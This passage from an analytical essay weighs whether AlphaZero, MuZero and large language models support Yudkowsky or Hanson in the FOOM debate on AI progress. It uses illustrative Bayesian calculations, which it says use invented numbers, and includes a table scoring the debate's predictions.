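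But a person who learns to design cars keeps and uses what they already knew about metal, money and other people, whereas AlphaZero started shogi from random weights. The human example is therefore better evidence for the power of a general *trained system*, like a language model, than for the power of a general method that produces narrow systems.

How easily jobs divide into separate tasks also matters. Managing a warehouse involves reading contracts, predicting demand and calming down an angry driver, sometimes in the same ten minutes. A set of narrow systems could do this only if something else split the job into parts and passed information between the systems. One reader of Hanson's reply compared this to a toolbox, in which a few tools used together can build most furniture without a separate tool for each piece. Drexler expects AI to develop in roughly this way. It could work, but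 as Hanson said, most of the difficulty would then be in combining the systems.

Even if the first three steps were all true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. They would show that once a sufficient method exists, many domains should fall at about the same time, because the method that solves one solves the others. This is a claim about the gaps between domains. It does not give the date when the method arrives, or how long the method takes to go from poor to excellent. The dates in this table are invented, to show the difference:

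| Scenario | Sufficient method arrives | Last domain falls |
|---|---|---|
| One general method, found early | 2030 | 2033 |
| One general method, found late | 2070 | 2073 |
| A separate method for each domain, found one by one | Never | 2050 |

The first three steps hold in both scenarios with a general method, yet those scenarios reach general capability 40 years apart. The scenario with no general method reaches it 23 years before the one that finds its general method late.

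The conclusion about gaps still matters, because people would have less warning if AI overtook them in many domains at about the same time. If each domain needed a separate method, people would see AI overtake translators, then accountants, then surgeons, and could adjust in between. With one general method, they might have three years to adjust to AI in every field.

The games themselves are a poor example of domains falling together, because AlphaZero went back over ground that separate programs had covered years apart.

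To show that general capabilities will arrive soon, and not only together, the argument needs further premises about how much computation and data general work requires, how fast both are growing, and whether a sufficient method already exists. To show that they will arrive suddenly, it needs Yudkowsky's evidence from the speed of progress in Go. That evidence is separate from AlphaZero's generality, and it is the evidence that Christiano's point about investment undermines.

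### How much should the evidence change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to see how large the effect should be. Suppose someone starts with a 30% probability that a few simple learning methods are enough for general capability. They then learn that the method that mastered Go has also mastered chess and shogi. If a few methods are enough, they think this result had a 0.9 chance of happening. If not, they think it had a 0.6 chance, since the three games are so similar. Every number here is invented. The new probability is

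(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%

Next they learn that a version of the method also does well at Atari, which is more of a surprise. They give this a chance of 0.6 if a few methods are enough and 0.3 if not:

(0.391 × 0.6) / (0.391 × 0.6 + 0.609 × 0.3) ≈ 56%

The Atari result isn't independent of the board game results, as this second step assumes, because MuZero builds on AlphaZero. Someone who has already seen AlphaZero succeed should be less surprised by MuZero whichever view is right. If the Atari result is only 1.3 times as likely, rather than twice as likely, when a few methods are enough as when they aren't, the probability becomes about 46% instead of 56%.

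Unreported failures weaken the evidence further. Suppose the laboratory tried five domains as hard as Atari and published only a success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99, if a few methods are enough, and 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, if not. The ratio is then about 1.2, so the probability rises only from 39% to 43%.

The estimate should also count disappointing results. AlphaStar needed nearly a million human games to get started at StarCraft II. If the probability of that result was 0.5 if a few methods are enough and 0.7 if they are not, it would bring the probability that a few methods are enough back down from 46% to about 37%.

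To get from these figures to a probability that general capability will come soon, the person also needs a view about timing. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance of general capability within 20 years if a few simple methods are enough, and a 30% chance if not. If those two chances were closer together, the figures in the last column would change less.

| Evidence counted | A few simple methods are enough | General capability within 20 years |
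|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 36% |
| Chess and shogi | 39% | 38% |
| Chess, shogi and Atari, treated as related | 46% | 39% |
| Chess, shogi and Atari, treated as independent | 56% | 41% |

Even the most generous reading, which nearly doubles the probability that a few methods are enough, adds only five percentage points to the forecast. The increase would be larger for someone who thinks general capability is almost impossible without a general method. But it is hard to find plausible inputs that make AlphaZero and MuZero strong evidence about when general capability will arrive.

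### What language models have settled

Hanson asked for evidence about broad systems, and there is now a good deal of it. In about 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of the post also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. A simple, standard transformer with a lot of computation beat many specialised algorithms without any extra training on their tasks, and a year later OpenAI made it much better by making it bigger. Kokotajlo was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead. After another year he estimated that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead.

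GPT-3 was one trained system with many skills, so it is stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's side than AlphaGo Zero was. The argument from GPT-3 doesn't depend on the disputed step from a general method to general capability.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written after GPT-4 came out, scores the predictions from the original debate of 2008 to 2013 and concludes that Hanson did a little better overall.

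| Point in dispute | Who was closer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is it promising to write human knowledge into a database by hand, as the Cyc project did? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Language models far surpassed Cyc without using it |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | AI advanced and brain copies did not |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Developers routinely reuse parts of one network in another |
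| Do improvements in one project help others? | Hanson, who said yes | Better transformers help with text, speech and images |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it | Most advances since 2012 needed far more computation |
| Does the right architecture make human knowledge unimportant? | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero did without it, and GPT-4 was trained on it |

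Computing power may matter most for pace. Progress has needed ever larger machines, which take time and money to build and are hard to hide. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and possibly on one from 1996. If that much hardware were enough, a small team with the right idea might produce general AI almost overnight.

Some of the post's scoring is open to challenge. It lists OpenAI's Dota 2 agent among the systems that needed human data, but OpenAI Five learned from self-play, with hand-written rewards. Commenters also disagreed about sharing knowledge between AI systems. One pointed out that two language models can't pass knowledge to each other directly, except by training one on the other's output, and that laboratories mostly train new models from scratch. Another gave Yudkowsky the clear advantage on short timelines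 and very general architectures, and Hanson the clear advantage on the importance of computation, large investments and big projects that sell to the world, which seems about right.

In 2017, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero to show that simple architecture is powerful and that accumulated human knowledge is not. Language models support the first claim, since the same basic network design handles law, programming and conversation. That is hard to reconcile with Hanson's expectation that broad systems would need complicated combinations of tools. But language models count against the second claim, because they learn from a large share of everything people have written. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which improved at mathematics by trial and error, had first learned from human text.

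Whether this makes language models simple depends partly on the definition, since their code is short but their weights hold an enormous amount of detail. During the original debate, Hanson predicted that future AI would get its power mainly from vast mental content and computing resources, which describes a large language model fairly well. Language models are also hard to classify under Sutton's essay, because they are the greatest success so far of learning at scale but are full of what people have already discovered.

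Competition between laboratories has looked more like what Hanson described. No company has stayed far ahead of the others, and methods such as DeepSeek's have spread quickly after publication. In the summer of 2026, the record on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, passed from Anthropic to OpenAI within six weeks.

The evidence on sudden progress is harder to interpret. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores between March and September 2026 was as abrupt as anything in Go. Yudkowsky's view allows for such jumps, but this one also fits Christiano's, since the benchmark was new and developers had only just begun to work on it. Overall investment in AI has grown enormously since 2021, as Christiano expected, yet models still took roughly three years to go from average to expert level on technical tests, far longer than weeks or hours.

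Language models also offer the best test yet of whether abilities in different domains improve together. Their skills at writing, programming and answering exam questions rose at roughly the same time, with no separate project for each. But in the summer when language models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, o3, which could discuss almost any subject, still played chess like a casual player. The gap is striking, even though the Olympiad models were different and probably stronger.
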